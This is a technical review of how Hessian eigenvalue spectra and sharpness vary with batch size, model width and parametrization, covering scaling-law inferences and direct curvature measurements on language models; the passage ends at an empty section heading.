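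### Batch size and gradient noise

Training with small batches changes the large eigenvalues even when the network and the learning rate stay the same. Cohen and colleagues trained their tanh network with a range of batch sizes. With large batches, the sharpness rose to about 2/η, as in full-batch training, and smaller batches gave lower sharpness. With batches of 8 and cross-entropy, the sharpness fell during most of training. It began to fall when the network's accuracy was only 66%, so confident predictions were probably not the cause.

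Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proposed that gradient noise moves the parameters towards flatter solutions. They model the set of solutions as the floor of a valley, along which the loss is constant but the steepness of the walls varies. Noise keeps pushing the parameters part of the way up the walls. The same displacement raises the loss less where the walls are less steep, so on average the gradient also pushes the parameters along the floor towards those places.

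In their model, the mean squared displacement in each steep direction settles at about (η/2S)(1 − S/M), where S is the batch size and M the number of training examples. The expected change per step in the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, is then about

−(η²/4S)(1 − S/M)‖∇T‖²,

where ∇T is the gradient of the trace along the valley floor. When the batch contains all the examples, S equals M and the effect disappears.

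The 2017 comparison of batch sizes used 1,000 examples and the same learning rate for batches of 10 and 512. If ‖∇T‖² is the same in both cases, the drift towards flatter regions, as calculated from the formula, is about 104 times as strong with batches of 10 as with batches of 512. This agrees with the smaller outliers that Sagun and colleagues measured for the small batches.

Wei and Schwab tested the prediction on a ResNet-18 and a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 500. From many points along each training run, they switched to full-batch gradient descent to reach the valley floor, then estimated the trace there. The trace fell on average as training went on. The theorem assumes that the noise is proportional to the Hessian. Wei and Schwab justify this by neglecting the remainder in the split that takes the probability of the correct label as the output. Kunstner and colleagues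 criticized this choice of output. The theorem also covers only the sum of the eigenvalues, so the largest could in principle rise while the sum falls.

Wei and Schwab trained a network with 6,220 parameters on 500 MNIST images, varying the learning rate and batch size so that it settled at different losses. The sum of its negative eigenvalues was almost exactly proportional to the training loss. Comparing negative eigenvalues across model sizes therefore also requires networks with similar losses.

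*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a formula for how far below the stability threshold, 2/η, the sharpness settles because of noise. The gap is proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the noise in the relevant direction. That variance is inversely proportional to the batch size, so doubling the batch size halves the gap if everything else is equal.

*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) argues that the sharpness of the full-batch loss can mislead when training uses small batches, and favours measuring curvature in the direction of the noisy updates. Giving every network the same learning rate and batch size may not be enough when comparing model sizes, because the networks can still settle at different sharpnesses if the noise in the steep directions changes with width.

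## The inference from language-model scaling laws

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the density of Hessian eigenvalues is roughly the same in language models of very different sizes. They inferred this from learning curves, without measuring a Hessian. Learning curves show how the loss falls during training, and they depend on several things besides the spectrum. If the inference is right, it greatly extends the earlier result, because their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, some 27,000 times as many as the largest network in the 2017 size comparison.

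### The Hessian in the gradient noise scale

The inference builds on earlier work about batch size. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, asked how large a batch can get before it stops speeding up training. The gradient computed on a batch of B examples is a noisy estimate of the true gradient G. Its covariance is Σ/B, where Σ describes how much the gradients of single examples vary. If the parameters move a distance ε times the estimated gradient, the expected change in the loss is, to second order,

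−ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B),

where H is the Hessian and tr denotes the trace. The first term is the progress, and the second is what curvature takes back, which is more when the gradient is noisy. With the best choice of ε, the expected progress equals that of a noiseless step divided by 1 + R/B, where

R = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

is the gradient noise scale. A batch of R examples gives half the progress of a noiseless step, and much larger batches add little.

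Because working with H takes a lot of computation, McCandlish and colleagues mostly used the simple noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², which equals R if all the eigenvalues of H are equal. They called that assumption unrealistic but found that the two quantities typically differ only by a small constant factor.

Suppose the loss with curvatures 20 and 1 has gradient (2, 1) at some point, and the single-example gradients there have variances 40 and 100 in the two directions. The noise scale is (20·40 + 1·100)/(20·4 + 1·1), or about 11, and the simple noise scale is 140/5 = 28. Doubling both curvatures while keeping the gradients fixed changes neither number.

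McCandlish and colleagues expected the noise scale to depend only weakly on model size at a given loss, because the number of parameters cancels in the ratio that defines it. They tested this by training three LSTMs, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time, on the Billion Word text collection. The networks had sizes of 512, 1,024 and 2,048. At equal training loss, the simple noise scale was about the same in all three. The larger networks ended with larger noise scales only because they reached a lower loss.

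This test provides little evidence about whether the spectra were similar. The formula for the simple noise scale does not include the Hessian, and the full noise scale stays the same if every eigenvalue is multiplied by the same factor. McCandlish and colleagues estimated the full noise scale only for a house-number classifier, by trying different step lengths. They do not cite Sagun et al. (2017), and their argument does not depend on the spectra being similar.

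A toy model in their appendix connects the simple noise scale to curvature. If the loss is quadratic and SGD with learning rate ε and batch size B has settled into random fluctuations around the minimum, the simple noise scale for a single direction with curvature λ is about 2B/(ελ). With many directions, λ becomes the average eigenvalue, weighted by the gradient noise in each direction. (The paper's formula has H² where this derivation gives H, but only H makes the units match.) The three LSTMs shared a learning rate and a batch size, so in this model their equal noise scales would imply equal average curvature. However, equal weighted averages would not show that the spectra were equal, and the LSTMs were still improving and were trained with the Adam optimizer instead of plain SGD.

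### One exponent for every model size

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and fitted a single formula to their learning curves:

L = (6.5 × 10¹³/N)^0.077 + (2,100/S)^0.76.

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that convert words and positions to vectors, and S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size. The first term is the loss a model of size N would approach with unlimited training and data. The second is the excess loss remaining after S steps, and it does not contain N.

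| Parameters | Size term | Excess at S = 21,000 | Excess at S = 42,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.00 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 billion | 2.35 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Kaplan and colleagues adjusted S by estimating how many steps each run would have needed with very large batches. They based these estimates on measurements of the critical batch size, which the noise scale approximately predicts. By their formulas, 250,000 steps at their usual batch size are equivalent to about 165,000 if the run ends at a loss of 4, but only 43,000 if it ends at 2.5. The adjustment removes much of the effect of gradient noise, making the curves easier to relate to the Hessian. But it also compresses the curves of the better models about four times as much, so the agreement between sizes depends on the adjustment being right. Their finding that the critical batch size at a given loss was the same for two sizes of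 transformer supports the adjustment.

They describe the fits as imperfect but compelling for such a simple formula. Final losses varied by about 0.05 between runs of the same model, which is half the excess at 42,000 steps. The second term could therefore differ moderately between model sizes without being noticed.

In three sentences, Kaplan and colleagues argue that the power law should provide information about the Hessian's spectrum, because the fits are best late in training, when the loss may be approximately quadratic. Since the same power law fits every model size, they infer that the eigenvalue density is probably "roughly independent of model size". Elsewhere in the paper, they write that explaining the learning curves quantitatively will require characterizing the spectrum. They cite Papyan, Ghorbani and colleagues, and Gur-Ari and colleagues, whose work dealt mainly with image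 classifiers. They do not cite Sagun et al. (2017), so the two claims that the spectrum is independent of size arose separately.

### From eigenvalues to a learning curve

Kaplan and colleagues do not spell out the connection, but it is short for gradient descent on a quadratic loss with learning rate η.

1. Let c be the initial distance from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. This direction contributes ½λc² to the excess loss.
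2. Each step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηλ, which is close to e^(−ηλ) when ηλ is small. After t steps, the contribution is ½λc²e^(−2ηλt).
3. Let ρ(λ) be the number of eigenvalues per unit of λ. With very many eigenvalues, the sum over directions becomes the integral ½∫λc²ρ(λ)e^(−2ηλt)dλ.
4. If λc²ρ(λ) = Aλ^(−0.24) for some constant A, substituting u = 2ηλt turns the integral into a fixed number times A(2ηt)^(−0.76).

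Doubling the number of steps then multiplies the excess by 2^(−0.76), or about 0.59, as in the table. With a single direction, the excess would decay exponentially, which is eventually much faster. The power law arises because the loss keeps falling along flatter directions after the steeper ones have converged.

*Tight Convergence Rate Bounds for Optimization Under Power Law Spectral Conditions* (2022) proves the converse, that if the loss falls as a power law under gradient descent with a constant learning rate, the spectral measure must follow a corresponding power law near zero. In the notation above, that measure is the weighted density λc²ρ(λ), not the eigenvalue density ρ(λ).

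### What else could produce the same curve

A learning curve fixes only the product of the eigenvalue density and the squared distance, so different spectra can produce identical curves.

| Squared distance c² along each direction | Density that gives an exponent of 0.76 |
|---|---|
| the same for every λ | λ^(−1.24) |
| proportional to 1/λ | λ^(−0.24) |
| proportional to λ^0.76 | λ^(−2) |

These spectra differ greatly in their share of small eigenvalues. If the density is proportional to λ^(−0.24) from zero to the largest eigenvalue, only 3% of the eigenvalues are below a hundredth of the largest. If it is proportional to λ^(−1.24) and the smallest eigenvalue is 10⁻¹⁰ times the largest, 99% are. The last row is close to the power laws that Xie and colleagues measured in image classifiers, where the k-th eigenvalue was roughly proportional to 1/k.

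Inferring the spectrum from the learning curve therefore requires knowing or assuming how far the starting point is from the minimum in each direction. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) explicitly assumes distributions for the starting point, the Hessian and the gradient noise, and derives power-law learning curves for SGD on a quadratic loss from them. Kaplan and colleagues state no assumption about the starting point, but their conclusion follows only if the distances depend on λ in the same way at every model size.

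The learning rate is a further problem, because the excess depends on the product ηλt, and Kaplan and colleagues used lower learning rates for larger models. If the logarithm in their rule of thumb is natural, the rule gives a learning rate of 0.0013 for a million parameters and 0.00035 for a billion, which is 3.8 times lower. For the two curves to coincide at equal numbers of steps, the larger model's eigenvalues would have to be 3.8 times as large, with each direction contributing as much to the initial excess as in the smaller model. Taken literally, the quadratic model then implies that the two spectra have the same form but different scales.

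The learning rate also changed within each run, following half a cosine wave down to zero after a warmup. In the quadratic model, the excess loss depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, which on this schedule grows by only 22% between the middle and the end of a run. For the excess to fall to 0.59 of its midpoint value by the end, the curve would need an exponent of 2.6 in the summed learning rate, not 0.76. Part of the late drop in loss probably comes from gradient noise shrinking as the learning rate falls, and the adjustment for batch size may not fully remove this effect. The fitted exponent is therefore hard to interpret as a property of the Hessian alone.

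Kaplan and colleagues also trained with Adam, or with the similar optimizer Adafactor for models above a billion parameters. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. If these divisors form a diagonal matrix P that changes slowly, training behaves like gradient descent on a loss whose Hessian is the preconditioned Hessian, P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), where H is the ordinary Hessian. For example, a loss with curvatures 20 and 1 trains as if both curvatures were 1 when Adam's divisors are also 20 and 1. A larger model whose curvatures and divisors were both 200 and 1 would have the same preconditioned spectrum, although its sharpness would be ten times as large. Agreement between learning curves therefore gives information about the preconditioned Hessian at best, whereas Sagun et al. (2017) measured the ordinary one.

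This inference assumes that the loss is close to quadratic late in training, which Meterez and colleagues (2026) examined for a language model. Even if that assumption holds, a common curve could come from something other than the spectrum. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) derive the shape of learning curves from bounds in convex optimization. Their formula uses the learning-rate schedule, the distance to the solution and the typical size of the gradients, but no eigenvalues.

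### Rank, fraction or form?

Even if none of these problems mattered and the weighted density λc²ρ(λ) were the same at every size, a model with seven times as many parameters could match the smaller model's density in at least two ways. Under similarity by rank, it would have the same number of eigenvalues around each λ as the smaller model, with the same distances c, and its extra eigenvalues would be so close to zero that they hardly affect the loss. Under similarity by fraction, it would have seven times as many eigenvalues around each λ, with squared distances one-seventh as large. The second case is no more contrived than the first, since the total squared distance from the starting point to the minimum would be the same as in the smaller model.

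The learning curves fit both readings. The common exponent on its own supports only similarity of form.

The curves also reflect a different part of the spectrum from the one Sagun and colleagues compared. In the quadratic model, a direction with eigenvalue λ has mostly finished contributing to the loss after about 1/(2ηλ) steps. With a constant learning rate η, the loss after 3,000 steps, where the warmup ended and the fit began, mainly reflects eigenvalues around 1/(6,000η), or one twelve-thousandth of the stability threshold 2/η. After 250,000 steps, it mainly reflects eigenvalues a million times smaller than the threshold. An outlier at 1% of the threshold would have mostly stopped contributing within about the first hundred steps.

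The inference is therefore about the bulk of the spectrum, while the best-supported part of the 2017 result is about the outlier eigenvalues, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

### Loss curves that collapse onto one another

Later work compared whole learning curves much more precisely. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict the next pixel of small images or the next character in records of chess games. They varied the models' width and used the maximal update parametrization (μP), a rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates so that the network's internal features keep changing during training at any width. They trained each model for the most compute-efficient length of time for its size.

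They then rescaled each curve. They plotted it against the fraction of training completed, subtracted the loss that no model could get below, and divided by what was left of the loss at the end. The rescaled curves of all the models nearly coincided. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the differences between sizes became smaller, for much of training, than the ordinary variation between runs of one model. (Dividing each run by its own final loss helps here, because much of the random variation late in a run is shared with its final value.)

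Most of this follows from a formula like that of Kaplan and colleagues, in which the reducible loss (the loss above its lower limit) is t^(−μ) + p^(−ν) for t training tokens and p parameters, in suitable units. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν), so the two terms stay in a fixed ratio as models grow. The rescaled curve after a fraction x of training is then (rx^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1), where r = ν/μ, which does not depend on p. If both exponents are 0.5, for example, every model's reducible loss a quarter of the way through training is 1.5 times its final value.

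The collapse is a more precise regularity than the 2020 fit, but it constrains the spectrum less, because rescaling removes the height of the curve. Suppose that every eigenvalue grew as the square root of the number of parameters, p, with each direction's initial contribution unchanged. The first term would become (t√p)^(−μ). Qiu and colleagues prove that curves made up of such terms also collapse, at least for large models, when each model trains for its most efficient length. With both exponents at 0.5, this length would grow as √p instead of p, and after a quarter of training every model's reducible loss would be about 1.67 times its final value, instead of 1.5 times. The models would still share a curve, but it would have a different shape. A collapse is therefore compatible with a spectrum that changes steadily with model size, and is evidence at most that the spectra have a similar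 form.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same regularity in language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. The loss curves collapsed when the models shared a learning-rate schedule, a ratio of training tokens to parameters, and a timescale over which the optimizer averages its updates. The Llama 2 models differ in the last two, and their curves did not collapse. Bergsma and colleagues explain the collapse with a quadratic loss that has a single curvature h, which cancels when they divide by the final loss. Two models whose curvatures differed tenfold would therefore have the same rescaled curve. This result follows partly from their assumption that the updates are random noise that does not depend on h.

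Bu and colleagues extended the collapse to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and to the Muon optimizer. They used training runs of models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout training. Such forecasts are useful whether or not the models' spectra match.

Qiu and colleagues also explain why the curves still collapse when the schedule changes. In a quadratic model, gradient noise adds about ¼η tr(Σ) to the loss late in training, where Σ is now the covariance of the batch gradients, rescaled by Adam's divisors. Curvature cancels here too, because along a direction with eigenvalue λ and noise variance σ², the squared distance from the minimum settles at about ησ²/(2λ), and multiplying by ½λ gives ¼ησ². Using a single fitted constant of 0.21 in place of ¼, they predicted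 transformer loss curves accurately across schedules, model sizes and training lengths.

Their most direct evidence about curvature comes from the gradient noise. They measured the ratio of tr(Σ) to the reducible loss and found that, for a given schedule, it depended on the fraction of training completed but hardly at all on model size. In linear regression, this ratio is about twice the trace of the Gauss-Newton matrix. If the same holds approximately for a neural network, the sum of the preconditioned eigenvalues does not grow with the model. That would count against similarity by fraction, under which the sum grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

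The evidence is better for Qiu and colleagues' other test case, a set of seven-layer networks trained on a regression task. Their widths ranged from 384 to 2,048 units, so the number of hidden-layer weights grew about 28-fold, and the ratio was again nearly independent of size. The inference from noise to curvature is less secure for the transformers, which were trained with cross-entropy, because Qiu and colleagues could not explain why the noise tracked the reducible loss and not the total loss.

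Qiu and colleagues did not measure the trace of the Hessian or of the Gauss-Newton matrix at different model sizes. They expected curvature to depend only weakly on size because earlier work had found this under μP. But μP lowers the learning rates of hidden layers as width grows, and Qiu and colleagues include those rates in the preconditioner. The sum of the preconditioned eigenvalues could therefore stay the same even if the ordinary Hessian's eigenvalues grew with width.

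## Networks of different width under different parametrizations

How curvature changes with width depends on what else changes with width. A unit that receives signals from N hidden units adds up N terms. If N doubles and the initial weights keep their typical size, the sum grows by a factor of about √2, and a gradient step that adjusts every weight also changes the sum more. Widening a network is therefore well defined only with a parametrization, which is a rule for how the initial weights, the output and the learning rate scale with N.

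Sagun and colleagues say little about their parametrization in the final version of the 2017 paper, except that they used standard initialization and that its effect on the Hessian "deserves a separate attention". Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) examined this effect for the largest eigenvalues in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*. They compared networks of different widths under three parametrizations and found that the sharpness was independent of width for most of training under only one of them, μP.

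### Three ways to widen a network

The table gives the rules for plain SGD and hidden layers of N units. The base learning rate η₀ is the same at every width.

| | Standard | Neural tangent (NTK) | μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of initial weights on signals from hidden units | 1/N | 1 | 1 |
| Factor multiplying the sums between hidden layers | 1 | 1/√N | 1/√N |
| Factor multiplying the output sum | 1 | 1/√N | 1/N |
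| Learning rate | η₀ | η₀ | Nη₀ |

With a fixed learning rate, each gradient step changes a standard network's output by an amount that grows with its width N, and training eventually diverges. For a two-layer linear network, *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) shows that stable training requires a learning rate that falls at least as fast as 1/N.

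In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) calculate that under the NTK parametrization, the output changes at the same rate at every width N, but the hidden features change by only about 1/√N. An infinitely wide network would therefore keep its initial features. μP makes the initial output smaller and the learning rate larger so that the features change by the same amount at every width.

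The names are not entirely settled. Vyas and colleagues use "standard" for the rule in the NTK column, and μP has several equivalent forms. For example, *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) keeps the gradient descent learning rate constant and initializes the output weights with variance 1/N².

The table shows how the rules affect curvature in the widened two-weight network, here with N hidden units. It gives the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix for squared error, multiplied by N under μP to account for the larger learning rate. The calculation assumes that the initial weights have their typical sizes, the output starts at zero and the steps are very small.

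| | N = 4, before training | N = 4, after | N = 100, before | N = 100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 5.39 | 101 | 101.02 |
| NTK | 2 | 2.24 | 2 | 2.01 |
| μP | 2 | 2.83 | 2 | 2.83 |

Under the standard and NTK parametrizations, a wide network can fit the target with tiny relative changes to its weights, so its curvature barely changes during training. Under μP, the relative weight change required is the same at every width, and so is the rise in curvature.

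### The same function with a different curvature

The loss 10x² has curvature 20. Substituting x = 10u gives 1000u², which has curvature 2,000, although every point still has the same loss. To take the same step in x, gradient descent on u needs a learning rate 100 times smaller, so the product of learning rate and curvature stays the same.

Noci and colleagues correct for this by studying γ²H instead of the Hessian H. In their notation, the output factor is 1/(γ√N) and the learning rate is η₀γ², with γ = 1 for NTK and γ = √N for μP. This rescaling puts the stability threshold at 2/η₀ for every width. Their statement that curvature doesn't depend on width under μP refers to γ²H. In their form of μP, the eigenvalues of H itself shrink in proportion to 1/N.

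Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used rescaling to argue against the idea that flat minima generalize better. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves every prediction unchanged. Curvature along the first layer's weights falls by a factor of α², and curvature along the next layer's rises by the same factor. Every minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has an equivalent one that is arbitrarily sharp.

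Dinh and colleagues prove that if the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, the same trick can push at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen bound. Not counting biases, n is 100 for the 2017 network with ten hidden units. So one could replace that network with one that makes identical predictions but has a very different spectrum.

Sagun and colleagues replied that all such measures of width are relative, that they compare relative values across setups, and that only a nonlinear transformation distorts relative widths. The last claim is right if one rescales all the parameters by the same factor, but not if one rescales them separately. For example, two minima with curvatures (20, 1) and (1, 20) are equally sharp. The linear substitution x = 10u for the first parameter changes the curvatures to (2000, 1) and (100, 20), which makes the first minimum 20 times as sharp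 as the second.

A better defence is that training does not choose arbitrarily among equivalent networks. If we rescale a network's weights to an equivalent point with higher curvature and keep the learning rate, training may be less stable there, so the higher curvature is informative. If we change only the parametrization and adjust the learning rates to match, neither training nor the eigenvalues of the Hessian multiplied by those learning rates change. Comparing these eigenvalues across networks of different widths makes sense, but it requires knowing the parametrization.

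### Sharpness across widths

In their main example, Noci and colleagues trained two-layer convolutional networks of different widths (numbers of filters) on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, using SGD with a batch size of 128. Under μP, the sharpness followed nearly the same curve at every width and settled close to the threshold 2/η₀. Under the NTK parametrization, the sharpness was lower in wider networks, as Cohen and colleagues had found. The best learning rate was the same at all widths under μP but not under NTK.

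Under the standard parametrization, wider networks started with more curvature, and large learning rates made training diverge. A warmup that gradually raised the learning rate over the first 1,000 or 2,000 steps let them reach the threshold and made the best learning rate more similar across widths.

The μP result also held for residual convolutional networks on Tiny-ImageNet and, for one epoch, on ImageNet. It held for a small transformer similar to GPT-2 on WikiText-2, and for the Adam and AdamW optimizers. With Adam, Noci and colleagues used the preconditioned Hessian, adjusted for μP's per-layer learning rates. They computed the top eigenvalues by repeated Hessian-vector products on one fixed batch per training run, so the absolute values may include the sampling error that Granziol and colleagues described.

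One test of whether small differences build up over time used a network of width 4,096 as a stand-in for an infinitely wide one and tracked the distance between it and narrower networks over ten epochs.

| Quantity under μP | Distance from the width-4,096 network |
|---|---|
| Sharpness | shrinks towards zero |
| Training loss | grows roughly as a power of time, with exponent above 0.6 |
| Top eigenvalue of the tangent kernel | grows roughly as the square of time |

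For a network with a single output, the tangent kernel is a matrix containing the inner product of the output gradients for each pair of training examples. Noci and colleagues call a quantity "super consistent" if it is close to its infinite-width value at practical widths and does not drift away from it during training. The sharpness meets this definition, but the loss and the kernel do not.

It may seem odd that the kernel drifts while the sharpness does not, because for squared error the kernel and the Gauss-Newton matrix have the same nonzero eigenvalues. But these networks used cross-entropy, where the Gauss-Newton matrix also contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Those shrink as the predictions become more confident. Networks of different widths can therefore have different kernels but the same sharpness, especially when the stability threshold holds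 the sharpness in place. (Noci and colleagues write that the matrix of these second derivatives approaches the identity as predictions improve, but for a confident softmax it approaches zero.)

They also analyzed a two-layer linear network with squared error, reducing its training to equations for three quantities: the function it computes and the summed squares and products of the weights in each layer. Under μP, these equations are the same at every width N, and only the starting values depend on N, with random deviations that shrink as 1/√N. If training ends at the edge of stability, the final sharpness is between 2/η₀ and a slightly higher value that does not depend on width. They do not prove that the whole training path is independent of width. Under the standard parametrization, the equations are also the same at every width, but one starting value grows in proportion to N.

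### Is it only the threshold?

All the networks shared η₀, so the stability threshold alone could have equalized their sharpness, as Noci and colleagues suggest. The standard networks with warmup fit this explanation, since they also reached the threshold. The main μP result on its own is therefore weak evidence that the data determined the size of the top eigenvalue.

In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner test by training fully connected networks with full-batch gradient descent to a chosen training loss, rather than for a fixed number of steps. For each network they found a critical learning rate, equal to 2 divided by the highest sharpness that training with infinitely small steps would reach. Raising the learning rate above this value lowers the final sharpness, while changing it below this value has little effect. Under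 μP, networks of different widths ended with similar sharpness even at these low rates, where the stability threshold does not limit sharpness.

This is the best evidence that equal sharpness under μP is more than an effect of the learning rate. It also avoids a weakness of the 2017 comparison, which compared networks at different losses. But it covers only small networks on simple image data, and Matveev and colleagues claim only "a certain width-independence" of the spectral properties.

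*Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* (Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida, 2026) plots final loss against the learning rate η at several widths. When the sharpness was near 2/η at every width, the curves did not shift, which agrees with the 2024 finding. With small batches, the sharpness was not near 2/η, and a measure of curvature along the gradients of individual batches explained the slope of the curves better than sharpness did.

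No general theory yet explains why learning rates transfer. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* covers linear networks. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) counts the width-independent sharpness as supporting evidence, but notes that a proof for generic networks is still an open question.

### Late training and greater depth

With cross-entropy, sharpness stops matching across widths late in training, even under μP. Noci and colleagues trained three-layer convolutional networks for longer and found that sharpness began its late fall earlier in the wider ones. The best learning rate shifted slightly in this phase. Data augmentation (random crops, flips and rotations) delayed the fall.

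Sagun et al. (2017) trained their networks well past saturation, so the networks had probably entered this phase. The 1/(ηt) decay could have brought the top eigenvalues back together by then, but the 2024 experiments do not show whether it did.

The 2017 networks differed only in width, but Noci and colleagues also varied the depth L. Depth-μP, an extension of μP for residual networks, multiplies the output of each block of layers by 1/√L before adding it to the signal.

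| Network | Sharpness at different depths | Does the best learning rate transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, one layer per block | nearly the same curve, but further below the threshold in deeper networks | yes |
| Convolutional, two layers per block | curves drift apart | no |
| Vision transformer | curves drift apart | no |
| GPT-2 on WikiText | curves drift apart | imperfectly |
| Convolutional, without the factor 1/√L | starts higher in deeper networks | no |

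In the last case, the best learning rate was about 0.53 for the 3-layer network and 0.068 for the 24-layer one. The results with one-layer blocks are further evidence that networks can have similar sharpness without all being at the threshold. The failures with more layers per block are a serious limitation because every transformer block contains several layers. For transformers, the finding that sharpness stays the same as models grow therefore applies mainly to increases in width.

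### Many kernel eigenvalues, one pass through the data

A year earlier, Vyas and colleagues had compared μP networks of different widths, training them mostly on examples they had not seen before. One of their datasets was CIFAR-5m, which has 5 million images similar to those in CIFAR-10, and they trained versions of ResNet-18 on it in a single pass. With batches of 2,000, the sharpness rose steadily to a final value and then fluctuated around it, and this behaviour was consistent across widths.

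The loss curves also matched for the whole pass once the width reached about 128. On harder tasks, the curves matched only for wider networks, with widths of at least about 512 for four passes through ImageNet and about 4,000 for one pass through the text collection WikiText-103. The loss of narrower networks matched that of wider ones at first but was higher later in training. These widths apply to a fixed length of training. Vyas and colleagues make no claim about the common practice of training larger language models for longer.

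Parametrization also changed how width affected training. μP and NTK networks were set up to behave identically at width 128 and then widened. The wider NTK networks learned more slowly, while the μP networks stayed close together. This doesn't contradict the earlier theory that the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues become independent of width under NTK, because that independence appears only at much larger widths.

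Vyas and colleagues' measurement of the tangent kernel may be their most useful one for testing the 2017 claim. They averaged the kernels of trained ResNet-18 networks over several random starting points and found that the eigenvalues agreed closely across widths. Because the kernel is linked to the Gauss-Newton matrix, this agreement supports similarity between eigenvalues of the same rank, well beyond the first few. The support is indirect because the networks were trained with cross-entropy, and averaging kernels removes some of the differences between individual networks.

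The result seems to conflict with the kernel drift that Noci and colleagues found. Repeated data may explain the difference. Noci and colleagues' networks passed through CIFAR-10 many times, and their losses also drifted apart. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on 200,000 images, the training losses no longer converged as width increased. Sagun and colleagues' networks trained repeatedly on 1,000 images, the regime where it is least certain that different widths will agree under μP.

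The kernels' eigenvectors did differ between widths. In narrower networks, more of the target function lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn. Networks with the same eigenvalues can therefore have different learning curves, which is another reason to doubt the inference that Kaplan and colleagues drew.

### Below the largest eigenvalues

Noci and colleagues cite Sagun et al.'s 2017 plot of 120 eigenvalues as early evidence that the Hessian spectrum is similar across model sizes at the end of training. Their own measurements support a more limited claim. They tracked three of the top ten eigenvalues of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using the top ten because the dataset has ten classes. The larger eigenvalues matched closely across widths, but the smaller ones differed early in training and then settled at lower values in narrow networks.

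Under μP, there is good evidence that the sharpness matches across widths, and some evidence that the next few eigenvalues match too. The agreement between eigenvalues of the same rank already weakens within the top ten. None of the experiments included a count of the outliers at each width, so the claim that their number stays fixed still depends on other work.

The trace is the only direct information about the bulk. In one residual network, the trace of γ²H depended on width at first but approached a common value across widths during training. Like the gradient-noise measurements of Qiu and colleagues, this is evidence against similarity by fraction across the whole spectrum.

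The bulk of the spectrum can vary greatly with width even if the trace stays constant. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights between hidden layers. The wider network could keep the same nonzero eigenvalues and add only zeros, or it could have four times as many bulk eigenvalues, each a quarter as large. Changes in the positive and negative eigenvalues could also cancel in the sum. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature on γ²H at several widths could distinguish these cases if it resolved the small eigenvalues.

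## Direct measurements on language models, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, several groups have measured the curvature of language models directly, at sizes from 93 million to 120 billion parameters. We learn a good deal about individual models from their results but little about the effect of size, because most of the studies measured a single size and the estimates for the largest models cover only a few extreme eigenvalues.

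### Size against detail

In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) released software that splits a Hessian-vector product across the graphics processors of one machine, and applied it to models with up to 70 billion parameters. Granziol and Juarev later reached 120 billion with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Both papers use stochastic Lanczos quadrature with few steps. Meterez and colleagues instead ran 1,200 steps on a model with 168 million parameters. Their rule of thumb is that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest.

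| Model | Parameters | Lanczos steps | Smallest resolvable eigenvalue, as a share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Meterez and colleagues | 168 million | 1,200 | about 1/1,400,000 |
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 20 | 1/400 |
| Llama distilled from DeepSeek | 70 billion | 10 | 1/100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 10 | 1/100 |

Memory is the main obstacle to running more steps. Meterez and colleagues stored all 1,200 Lanczos vectors to keep them perpendicular, which took about 750 gigabytes across 16 processors. Storing that many vectors for the 70-billion-parameter model would take more than 300 terabytes. Granziol kept only the latest vectors, and ghost eigenvalues appeared within 25 steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Granziol therefore recommends fewer than 20 steps and often used ten.

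Ten steps give ten points on the curvature axis. For the 70-billion-parameter model, measured on Wikipedia articles, nine of the points lay between −82,222 and 21,408 and together accounted for about 50 eigenvalues. The tenth, at 0.0145, represented all the remaining eigenvalues. On news text, the corresponding point lay at 0.0000011, about 13,000 times closer to zero. Granziol expects that a different random starting vector would usually give a value like the one for news text. Each run used only one starting vector, so the estimate contains almost no information about the bulk of the spectrum.

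Measuring each layer separately would take less memory, but it would leave out the curvature that links layers. Granziol and Juarev tested this on Qwen-0.6B by multiplying random vectors by the full Hessian and by a version without the cross-layer terms. On average, the difference between the two products was 94% as long as the full product. A comparison across model sizes that treats layers as independent could therefore miss much of the change in curvature.

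### A head as large as the vocabulary

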